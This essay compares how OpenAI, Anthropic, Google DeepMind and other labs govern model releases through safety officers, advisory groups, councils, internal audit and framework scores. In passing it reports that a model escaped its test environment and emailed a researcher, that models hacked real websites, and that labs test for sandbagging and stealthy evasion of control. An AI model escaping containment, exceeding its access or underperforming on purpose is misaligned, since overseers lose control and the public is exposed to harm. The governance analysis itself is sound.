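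At OpenAI, the SAG has to both challenge the evidence and recommend what to do about it. Separating the two jobs seems better, because a critic who doesn't have to propose a launch plan has less reason to soften the criticism. But Anthropic's current policy requires only "comprehensive internal feedback" and does not mention the Stress-Testing Team, so the company could disband the team without changing its rules.

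Safeguards staff handle fraud, hacking and other misuse of released products. They also work on the classifiers, automated filters that block help with biological weapons. OpenAI originally divided its safety staff by how severe or distant the harm was, while Anthropic's division is more between people who measure what a model can do and people who stop users from misusing it.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

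Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had not used before. It had planned four layers of protection against misuse: limits on access, classifiers that check live conversations, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the classifiers (Anthropic, 2026). ASL-3 also required stronger security against theft of the model.

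Anthropic announced that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for these measures, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not determined that the model could do this. One piece of evidence was a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average and those who had only the internet scored 25 percent, according to the model's system card. That is a large difference, though writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out.

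The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force let the company keep its ordinary protections only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so uncertainty led almost automatically to ASL-3. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

The final decision belonged to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RSO. According to AI Productivity, co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan had taken over as RSO in 2024 from co-founder and chief technology officer Sam McCandlish.

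The weakest part of the case is that Anthropic loosened its rules shortly before the launch. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before it needed them. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees or others with access who might steal the model. Anthropic argued that people seeking weapons would more likely get around the filters than obtain a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one anyway. The argument is reasonable, but making it a week before a launch invites the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the old standard in time.

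The pilot review that summer did not settle whether the biological protections were good enough, since it was about sabotage by the models themselves.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws as part of a programme called Project Glasswing. The same day, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risk of the model itself causing harm.

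For the system card, Anthropic had experts attack the model, ran two trials of how much it helped people with biology, and surveyed its own staff. It also gave examples of the model falling short of the company's researchers. Some of this evidence depended on subjective judgment. In February, Anthropic had already admitted that ruling out that Opus 4.6 had reached its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

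Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because it could find and exploit software flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) also reports that the model had escaped its isolated test environment and emailed a researcher. But Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for cybersecurity, which Mowshowitz considers odd (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

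This makes the case hard to use as evidence for Anthropic's system. The company held back its best model, probably at considerable cost, though no threshold in its policy required this. The decision is good evidence of the judgement of Anthropic's leaders in April 2026, but much weaker evidence of what would happen under leaders who wanted to release such a model.

The recorded objections are weak. An analysis on gentic.news suggested that Anthropic's internal process may have become less rigorous under pressure when it gave the model to its launch partners, but nobody has confirmed this. The analysis also suggested that giving such powerful companies early access might be riskier than a later public release, because they have more resources and could use the model quickly. That seems unlikely, because a large bank is much easier to identify and hold responsible than an anonymous user.

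The same month, following an outside tip, Anthropic found that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key for several models. According to The Next Web, they had access to Mythos Preview, a restricted release, for about two weeks, without the filters that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody stole the model's weights.

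Anthropic released the next version in two forms. The company says Claude Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those blocks and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

### What reviewers made of the Risk Reports

METR reviewed the February 2026 report's section on AI that automates research. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had a draft of Anthropic's internal review, five passages missing from the public report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both the original and updated reviews because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report (METR, 2026).

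In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent incidents had made it less certain.

One reviewer was an instance of Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to internal documents, code and Slack channels and asked whether the draft left anything out. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web's summary, it called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised Anthropic for withholding a whole incident that was unusually informative about alignment. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published the report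 without fully addressing them.

The model's review also disclosed that Anthropic's senior staff had disagreed about whether to make this change. OpenAI has published nothing similar about disagreements in the SAG. A Claude model is an odd choice to review a report on Claude models, as the review acknowledges, but it can read far more internal messages than a human reviewer could.

The terms for outside human reviewers were fairly restrictive at first. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report for METR, and Anthropic could veto its publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, and had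 the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made it remove anything. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic moved in the same direction five days later, when it determined in an amendment to its share sale prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment, in which Anthropic based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall progress. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had written in a system card that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

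Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and leaves out important information. If no existing model has crossed it, the company could argue that this duty has not begun. The RSO decides such questions of interpretation, much as the SAG helped OpenAI decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against misalignment. Anthropic could avoid a similar dispute by treating the outside review as required from now on.

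Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review, but it did not request one for the August report. Mowshowitz thought it should request one next time at the latest. METR's reviews make this less worrying, though METR reviews at the company's invitation, and the company could stop inviting it.

### Breaches and how Anthropic handled them

In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic reported several ways in which it had fallen short:

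- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or try several times.
- Tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. It began tracking the gaps in its testing and extended the time allowed between rounds from three months to six. The extension made sense because staff had rushed tests to meet the shorter deadline, but some scepticism is reasonable because Anthropic changed the deadline after missing it.

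Anthropic disclosed a much larger failure in August 2026. From May 2025, when it introduced the new protections with Opus 4, until April 2026, the biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted these contractors, often poorly. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer would have seen a dangerous request.

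Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk, but most came from the company's own teams and nearly all the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic also revised its February estimate of the biological risk from very low to low.

This seems hard to reconcile with the rules of the time. Since 2024 Anthropic had required "a combination of access controls and monitoring" when it used lighter safeguards for internal use or trusted users. Here the monitoring was off and the vetting was weak. The February Risk Report did not treat these platforms as a source of risk, even though internal critics had reviewed it and two executives had approved it.

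Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of a cybersecurity test and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to search its old records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the failures to poor operational security and its models' willingness to take harmful actions, and describes plans for an independent review by METR. The August report also disclosed that Anthropic had trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had left some agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

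Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had published so much that it could have kept private. He is right to give it credit, because fewer companies will disclose their failures if critics punish only those that do. But Anthropic found its largest failures late, and it said the filter gap made other unknown problems more likely.

Employees who suspect a breach can report it anonymously, and they can go to an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, and an outsider checks compliance with the policy's main procedures about once a year. These protections are better than any in OpenAI's 2025 framework, though the annual check does not assess whether decisions were wise.

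### One officer or a committee?

The best argument for a single officer is that people know whom to blame. If the RSO approves a model that should have waited, the RSO and the chief executive are responsible. A member of the SAG can say that the group was divided, or that leadership ignored its advice. The RSO also has to approve decisions, while the SAG only recommends them, and people tend to review a decision more carefully when they have to approve it.

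But Kaplan and McCandlish each already had another senior job that involved building the models when they became RSO. In the terms that Schuett borrows from banking, the same person worked in the first line, which owns the risk, and the second line, which challenges it. Suppose a test result might delay a model that Kaplan's researchers have spent a year on. As RSO he should want another month of tests, but as chief science officer he has strong reasons to want the model released. He may well decide correctly, but the company has made that harder by giving him both jobs.

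Seniority also has advantages. A co-founder can tell the chief executive that a launch has to wait, and is hard to fire for saying so. A full-time safety officer three levels down would have fewer conflicts of interest but might not get a meeting with the chief executive.

A committee is probably better at noticing what nobody has thought to ask. The filter gap began with a setting in a contractor platform that had little to do with the biology tests, and a review group member who managed outside vendors might have raised it. Instead of using a committee, Anthropic gives the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, far more than could sit on one. But reading a report doesn't oblige anyone to question it, and with 200 readers, each can easily assume that someone else has checked.

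On balance, the officer's power to approve is worth keeping, and it would be more valuable if approval were the officer's only duty. Anthropic could appoint a senior person from outside research, let only the board remove them, and give them a small standing group from security, policy, law and vendor management. This would combine the SAG's range of expertise with the officer's power to approve. It would also relieve the RSO of an odd mix of duties, since the same person now proposes the rules, interprets them, approves decisions under them and receives complaints about violations.

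### Jacob Coxon's resignation and Anthropic's answer

The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and estimated the risk over the next decade at more than 10 percent. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), Coxon thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, while Hubinger considered current models low-risk.

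Coxon objects to building the technology at all under these conditions. The RSO's job is to judge whether the next step is acceptable, so the RSO could follow every rule and still have no answer to his objection.

Days later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow the improvement of its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress since roughly the summer had convinced him that preventing harm would take more time. Trent was unimpressed by the timing and considered warnings of catastrophe part of Anthropic's marketing.

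Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's strategy more fully in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the danger of AI depends heavily on how companies build it, so a careful company at the frontier can reduce the danger by setting an example that others copy. He concedes that Anthropic has "made many mistakes" and that leading the field also speeds it up, but believes the record supports the strategy. He still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", as he promised in September.

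On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is a real commercial sacrifice, which counts against Trent's view that the warnings are only marketing. But it does not by itself stop Anthropic from using stronger models internally, and the company had already kept one, Model 2, for its own use. The danger behind its November determination also lies in internal use, since a model can speed up AI research without being released to customers.

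## Google DeepMind: safety councils and release review

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Google, and both have councils that can review a launch. Google named three of these councils in its safety framework in February 2025. It removed the names in September, and its rules now leave the decision to an "appropriate governance function". Anthropic's policy, by contrast, identifies the two people who accept a model's risks.

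### The three councils

Google's main capability thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets an "alert threshold" a little lower, and when a model reaches it, staff draw up a response plan. Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) listed three councils as examples of the bodies that would review and approve the plan.

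| Council | Remit | Known leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council | Protects the company's processes, systems and research against extreme risks from powerful future AI | Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist |
| Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council | Judges research and projects against Google's AI principles, and advises the teams behind them | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, who leads work on responsibility, have co-chaired it |
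| Google Trust & Compliance Council | The framework gives only its name | None named |

According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the first two councils work closely together. They probably have to, because a current project can also pose an extreme risk, for example if a model can help make a biological weapon.

On paper, these councils were stronger than OpenAI's SAG because they could give approval, whereas the SAG only makes recommendations. But Google introduced the list of councils with "such as" and used "and/or" within it, so approval from any one council, or from some other body, would have been enough. A team with a difficult model could in principle have chosen the council that seemed most likely to approve it.

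Legg's council also had to review periodically how Google was implementing the framework. Google credits Legg as a contributor to it, so he was partly checking his own work. That is hard to avoid when few senior people understand the subject, but it is a good reason to involve a council from outside the laboratory.

### How the rules have changed

Google has rewritten the framework twice since then. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that version 3.0 covers more risks and refines how Google assesses them. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, is the latest that Google DeepMind lists.

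| | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Three councils, as examples | An "appropriate governance function" | The same |
| What needs approval once a model reaches a threshold | Full public releases | All releases outside Google, and large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research | Releases outside Google, and high-risk internal use of models that might speed up AI research or escape control |
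| What the reviewers read | A safety case | A safety case | An assessment of residual risk, plus a safety case if the model has reached a CCL |
| Explicit option to put development on hold | Yes | No | No |

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) does not mention any of the councils. Version 3.1 (2026) adds a three-sentence section on governance. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, and procedures for raising problems with more senior people, but names nobody. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but describes this section as "thin", and notes that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

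Google now requires approval for more kinds of release. It also added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control.

Google cannot release a model that has reached a threshold to outside users until a governance function accepts the remaining risk. Google does not name this function, and its wording could describe either a council of specialists or a single executive responsible for meeting a launch date.

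Google can still hold back a release by refusing that approval. Adequate security is the only remaining condition for further developing a model that has reached a threshold. The reviewers may also consider whether a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any change it makes to its requirements for that reason, but Google's framework contains no such promise.

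### Where two kinds of evidence meet

Google keeps its rules for everyday harms separate from its rules for catastrophic ones. In an account of its responsible AI work, Google (2026) describes content safety policies and a Prohibited Use Policy, which cover child safety, sexual content, medical information and dangerous content. It lists the Frontier Safety Framework separately, as a way to manage newer risks from the most advanced models.

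The evidence from both sides comes together when staff assess residual risk. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the steps under version 3.1 are roughly these:

1. Testers run "early warning evaluations" based on specific threats, and give the model tools and extra computing power to bring out its full ability.
2. If the model has reached a threshold, staff add safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring, identity checks and account bans.
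3. Staff attack the safeguards to see how often the model refuses and how easily someone can get around the refusals.
4. They consider how many people will have access, and how often anyone has tried to misuse models in this way.
5. The governance function decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The fourth step depends on the kind of evidence product safety staff collect, and Google allows weaker safeguards if attempted misuse has been rare. This is sensible for scams, which are common enough to measure. It is riskier when a model gains a new ability to help with weapons, because people had little reason to ask earlier models for help that those models could not give.

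Monitoring continues after release. If staff learn something that materially changes a safety case, they have to send it back to the governance function.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, while version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework was in force. Critics complained that people were using the model before Google had published a safety report on it. Google replied that the release was experimental, and it published a short model card in April.

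Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, said the company would publish a detailed technical report once for each family of models, and that the next would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. The card described 2.5 Pro as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks.

Google's position has some merit. An early release can reveal problems that testers missed, and a long report is soon out of date if the model changes a month later. But people who use a preview are exposed to its risks, and Google decides how long to call a model a preview.

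The label also affected the review. Version 2.0 required a governance body to approve the safety case only before "general availability", which Google defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. That rule would not have required approval before people could use a preview, even one that had reached a CCL. Google may have done a full review anyway, but outsiders had no way to check, and the missing report made them more suspicious.

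Google has since fixed much of this. Version 3.0 extended the approval rule to all external releases, and Google published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* as a separate document in November 2025. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon, published less than a year later, is more than 90 pages long.

A long report is good evidence that Google tested a model, but weaker evidence that a council questioned the results. To judge whether one did, outsiders would need to know which body met, when, and whether it asked for changes. Version 3.1 does not require Google to publish any of this. Its disclosure section mainly covers telling governments when a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and even then Google only "aims" to share information.

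### Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against thresholds in several areas:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The CCL is enough help for people with low to medium resources to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google also tested the lower tracked level, and considered whether the model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose.
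- **Cybersecurity.** The CCL is enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on that scale.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The CCL is the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. Google still calls this threshold exploratory.
- **Loss of control.** Google tested for the ability to speed up or automate AI research, and for stealth. It also assessed whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions.

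Outside organisations also tested the model in the first three areas. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

That finding depends partly on how Google defines its threshold. In version 2.0, a model reached the lower research threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, and Google gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Since version 3.0, the model must already have been used this way, and Google no longer gives the example. A new model can therefore hardly reach the threshold before anyone has worked with it, and reviewers must decide how much acceleration is substantial. The alert threshold should give some earlier warning. Anthropic kept a doubling as its threshold and determined in November that it had reached it. Both companies could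 be right, since they have different models, but Google's wording makes it easier to keep finding that the threshold hasn't been reached.

Google released Argon in two stages. On 30 September it gave the model to members of its Fairwind Program, more than 650 organisations including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that these members get a version without the usual limits on cybersecurity work. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for pre-release access to models, and was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

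The first stage gave cybersecurity defenders a head start, much as OpenAI and Anthropic had done with their own models. Version 3.1 lets Google skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release, for example to "a small number of trusted testers", if the governance function accepts the risk. Applying that exception to a release to hundreds of organisations, with the cybersecurity limits removed, would require a very broad reading of it, even though vetted companies pose far less risk than anonymous users.

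Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon by then, and internal teams also get the less restricted version. The framework requires no approval for the risk of employee misuse, because Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient. That may be true of its own staff, but a company should at least check who counts as internal. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that tens of thousands of poorly vetted contractors had been using its models without biological filters.

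Once a model has reached one of the thresholds for AI research or stealth, high-risk internal use needs approval. Google's examples are building internal security systems and automating AI research. Other cases would be harder to classify. Riley reports that Argon's agents are rewriting Google code in the programming language Rust, including the core of its Fuchsia operating system, more than 800,000 lines long. A flaw there could affect every device that runs the system. Separate monitors watch Argon and can stop it, but somebody still has to decide whether such a project is high-risk.

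Under Google's rules, if Argon reached a threshold, the "appropriate governance function" had to accept the risk before the public launch. The rules do not make clear whether that meant Legg's council, the Trust & Compliance Council or an executive.

### Who can stop a launch inside Google?

Google had lawyers, compliance staff and security engineers long before it had Gemini, which gives its AI developers some advantages. They can use security systems that Google already tests by trying to break in. Reviewers from the parent company may also have less at stake in a particular model than the people who built it.

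But these reviewers mostly ask whether a product breaks a law or a company policy, and a dangerous model may break neither. They will probably depend on Google DeepMind's testers to judge how dangerous a model is. Three reviews of the same test results provide much less assurance than three independent reviews, and each reviewer may be less careful because two others are also checking.

More layers also make a disagreement harder to follow. The biology testers might want another month, and the Responsibility and Safety Council might agree, while the company's lawyers see no legal obstacle to launching on Tuesday and Google's business customers are waiting for the model. The framework has "escalation procedures" for such cases, so the question would presumably go to someone more senior, but Google does not specify whether that person runs the laboratory or the whole company. At OpenAI, by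 contrast, it is known that the chief executive or a person he designates decides.

The layers of review may well make it easier to delay a launch, since any one of several reviewers can withhold approval. They also make it easier for a warning to get lost, because a tester who can't persuade their manager may not know which other reviewer can act on it. Unlike OpenAI's framework, Google's does not name a board committee that could take up the matter.

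Google could solve much of this without changing how it reviews models. In each safety report, it could name the body that accepted the risk and the senior person who would have made the final decision if that body had refused.

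## How the arrangements compare, what laws require and whether such bodies work elsewhere

Most large AI companies disclose less about who reviews a dangerous model than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Of the seven compared below, only OpenAI names a standing group of employees that advises leadership on severe risks, and only Anthropic describes in detail an officer whose duties include approving releases. "Undisclosed" means the company has not specified the point in its safety framework. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (which makes the Grok models) reflect their 2025 frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined these four frameworks and eight others.

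| Company | Who tests | Who advises | Who decides | Who appoints the advisers | Who can reverse the decision | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness staff | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Leadership | Leadership | The board | Test results and reasons for major releases, but not the SAG's advice |
| Anthropic | The Frontier Red Team and other specialists | Internal critics and usually outsiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | No standing committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive each Risk Report decision and must approve the report in one situation | Risk Reports, with some passages removed |
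| Google DeepMind | Its own staff and outside organisations | Undisclosed since September 2025 | An "appropriate governance function" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Model cards and safety reports |
| Meta | Its own staff, with outside experts where relevant | Company leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The risks it covers and documentation for its models |
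| Microsoft | Its own staff | No committee described | Designated senior executives | No committee described | Undisclosed | Each model's capabilities, limits, test results and risk rating |
| Amazon | An evaluation team | No committee described | Senior leadership | No committee described | Undisclosed | The risks it covers and documentation for its models |
| xAI | Its own staff | No committee described | Undisclosed | No committee described | Undisclosed | The risks it covers and some test results |

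Where companies name the people who decide, they are executives. At Amazon, the evaluation team must report any result above a capability threshold to the chief security officer, the lawyers and the senior vice-president in charge of developing the model. Telling the vice-president makes sense because they can order the fix, but they also have the most to lose from a delay.

Two smaller developers have arrangements that none of the seven has adopted. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has a governance board of four people: its top lawyer, the head of technology risk and two executives in charge of responsible AI. None of their titles suggests responsibility for launching a model. But neither company builds the most capable models, and a strict rule is easy to adopt if it never delays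 an important product. Stelling and colleagues raise the same doubt about ambitious promises from companies outside the frontier.

### Scores for the written rules

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, published their study in December 2025 and later revised it. They graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. On each criterion, a framework gets one of seven scores between 0 and 100 percent, and wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may". One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked all the results.

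The criterion closest to the SAG is whether a company has a body that has enough expertise in risk, meets regularly and advises management on risk decisions. It is one of six equally weighted criteria in a category called advisory and challenge, which makes up a fifth of the governance score. Governance makes up a quarter of the total, so this criterion accounts for about 0.8 percent of a company's overall score. OpenAI's 90 percent on it adds three-quarters of a point to its total of 33.

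| Company | Advisory committee | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 33% |
| G42 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 25% | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
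| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic get similar total scores with nearly opposite designs. OpenAI has advisers and a board committee but no risk officer, while Anthropic has a risk officer but gets only occasional advice. A company that copied the best rule on every criterion would score 75 percent on governance, compared with a median of 20 percent. Most of these rules already exist somewhere in the industry, so the low scores probably reflect what companies have chosen to adopt more than what is possible.

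Some of the zeros are misleading. G42 scores zero for an advisory committee because the researchers counted its governance board as a decision-making body and gave it 90 percent under a separate heading. (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses.) OpenAI's 90 percent also needs care, because the criterion does not cover whether leadership picks its own advisers or can bypass them, both of which are true at OpenAI. The researchers partly accounted for this elsewhere by giving OpenAI 50 percent for having people who can challenge management.

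The larger limitation is that the study grades written commitments, not conduct. xAI promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. OpenAI had promised no minimum testing time, so the time it gave testers for GPT-4o could not affect its score. Google DeepMind lost marks when it removed the names of its three safety councils, although the councils may have kept meeting as before. In addition, Anthropic's scores are for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

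Companies can also behave better than their rules require. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish, but Anthropic still let METR disclose whether the company had demanded any cuts to the November 2026 review. This is an improvement, though Anthropic could withdraw that permission for the next review without breaking its policy.

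The individual scores are more useful than the totals, because the weights are a matter of opinion. If OpenAI abolished the SAG, its total would fall by a point or two and it would remain far ahead of G42, which is in third place. But it would lose the only body its rules require to read all the evidence on a model before leadership decides.

### The case for internal audit

Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, scored zero on internal audit, the third line in the three lines model. Schuett argues that frontier developers need internal audit because any company's directors usually work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. The head of internal audit reports to the directors without going through the chief executive, and tells them how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of a risk.

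Schuett expects three benefits:

- **Finding bad risk management.** Auditors could ask why a company tests for some abilities and not others, whether its results predict what happens outside the laboratory, and whether researchers play down bad news about their own model. They could also sit in on meetings and interview staff to see whether people follow the safety framework or only tick its boxes.
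- **A better-informed board.** He cites OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information, though he admits that it is hard to know what an auditor would have changed.
- **Somewhere to take concerns.** An engineer whose manager wants to release a worrying model could go to the auditors, who do not work for that manager. Sensitive information would also stay inside the company.

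The first benefit seems the most valuable, and the biological filters missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms are a good example. Experts who argue about how well a filter works can easily assume that it is switched on. An auditor's job includes listing every place where people can reach a model and checking that the filter runs in each. The work is dull and needs little knowledge of biology, but an auditor doing it might have found the fault in weeks.

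Auditors with access to the records of OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board could also have quickly checked how many GPT-4 features it had approved and told OpenAI's old board.

An auditor would have helped less in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor can fairly easily check that the SAG considered the model's autonomy, but judging whether the SAG reached the right conclusion takes the same rare expertise that the SAG needs.

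Schuett concedes that audit adds friction, because busy researchers have to answer questions and may fear what the auditors will find. He thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of OpenAI's methods for assessing GPT-4, and that this could have delayed the model by weeks or months beyond the six months the company spent on safety work. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

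Internal auditors are officially independent, but executives can also capture them through informal influence, so Schuett wants external auditors and independent testers as well. This resembles the SAG's problem but is milder, because auditors at least answer to the board.

The last limit is that an audit team's value depends on its members, and few candidates understand both auditing and frontier AI. There is also no established method for auditing an AI developer's safety work. A weak team could do harm if having one made directors less careful. More reports may not help either, because a board that hears from too many checkers can suffer what auditors call "assurance fatigue".

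Schuett does not expect companies to solve this voluntarily. He argues that developers should not "grade their own homework" and that regulation may eventually have to require internal audit, as it does in banking.

### Release decisions without a common standard

Auditors and advisers both need a standard to judge decisions against, and AI companies have not agreed on one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that in aviation, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI companies set their own thresholds, and crossing one means stopping at some companies but adding safeguards and continuing at others.

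OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". It has not put a number on "acceptable", and neither has anyone else. All twelve companies in the scoring study got less than 25 percent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. An adviser at any of them is therefore much easier to overrule, because the adviser can say that a risk seems too high but can't show that it exceeds an agreed limit.

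Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies rarely explain how they add risks together. Suppose a model carries slightly worrying risks in biology, in cybersecurity and from its ability to work alone. Each might be acceptable separately, but nobody has established how to judge them together, or whether one unacceptable risk should always stop a release. Some older industries let a company accept a new risk if it removes at least as much risk elsewhere. This probably does not work for AI, since fewer scams do not make up for a greater chance of a pandemic. The SAG sees the evidence on every subject, but it has no accepted method for weighing the risks against each other or in combination.

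Safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe, are one popular answer. Google DeepMind's reviewers read one when a model reaches a critical threshold. Ziosi and colleagues warn that engineers designed safety cases for mature technology, where they already knew most of what could go wrong. A safety case cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, so a long and careful one may give its readers a false sense of safety. This is a good reason to keep people whose job is to attack the argument, as Anthropic has done with its Stress-Testing Team, though less of a reason to give up safety cases, because an argument with visible gaps is easier to attack than a general assurance.

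Ziosi and colleagues know far less about how companies decide to use a new model internally than about how they release one to the public. They cite researchers who suspect that many companies have no real procedure for deciding on internal use. They classify this as a failure to apply known practices rather than a scientific problem. That seems right, since OpenAI did not need a research breakthrough to require written advice from the SAG before it restarted Astra's training.

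### What the EU, New York and Illinois require

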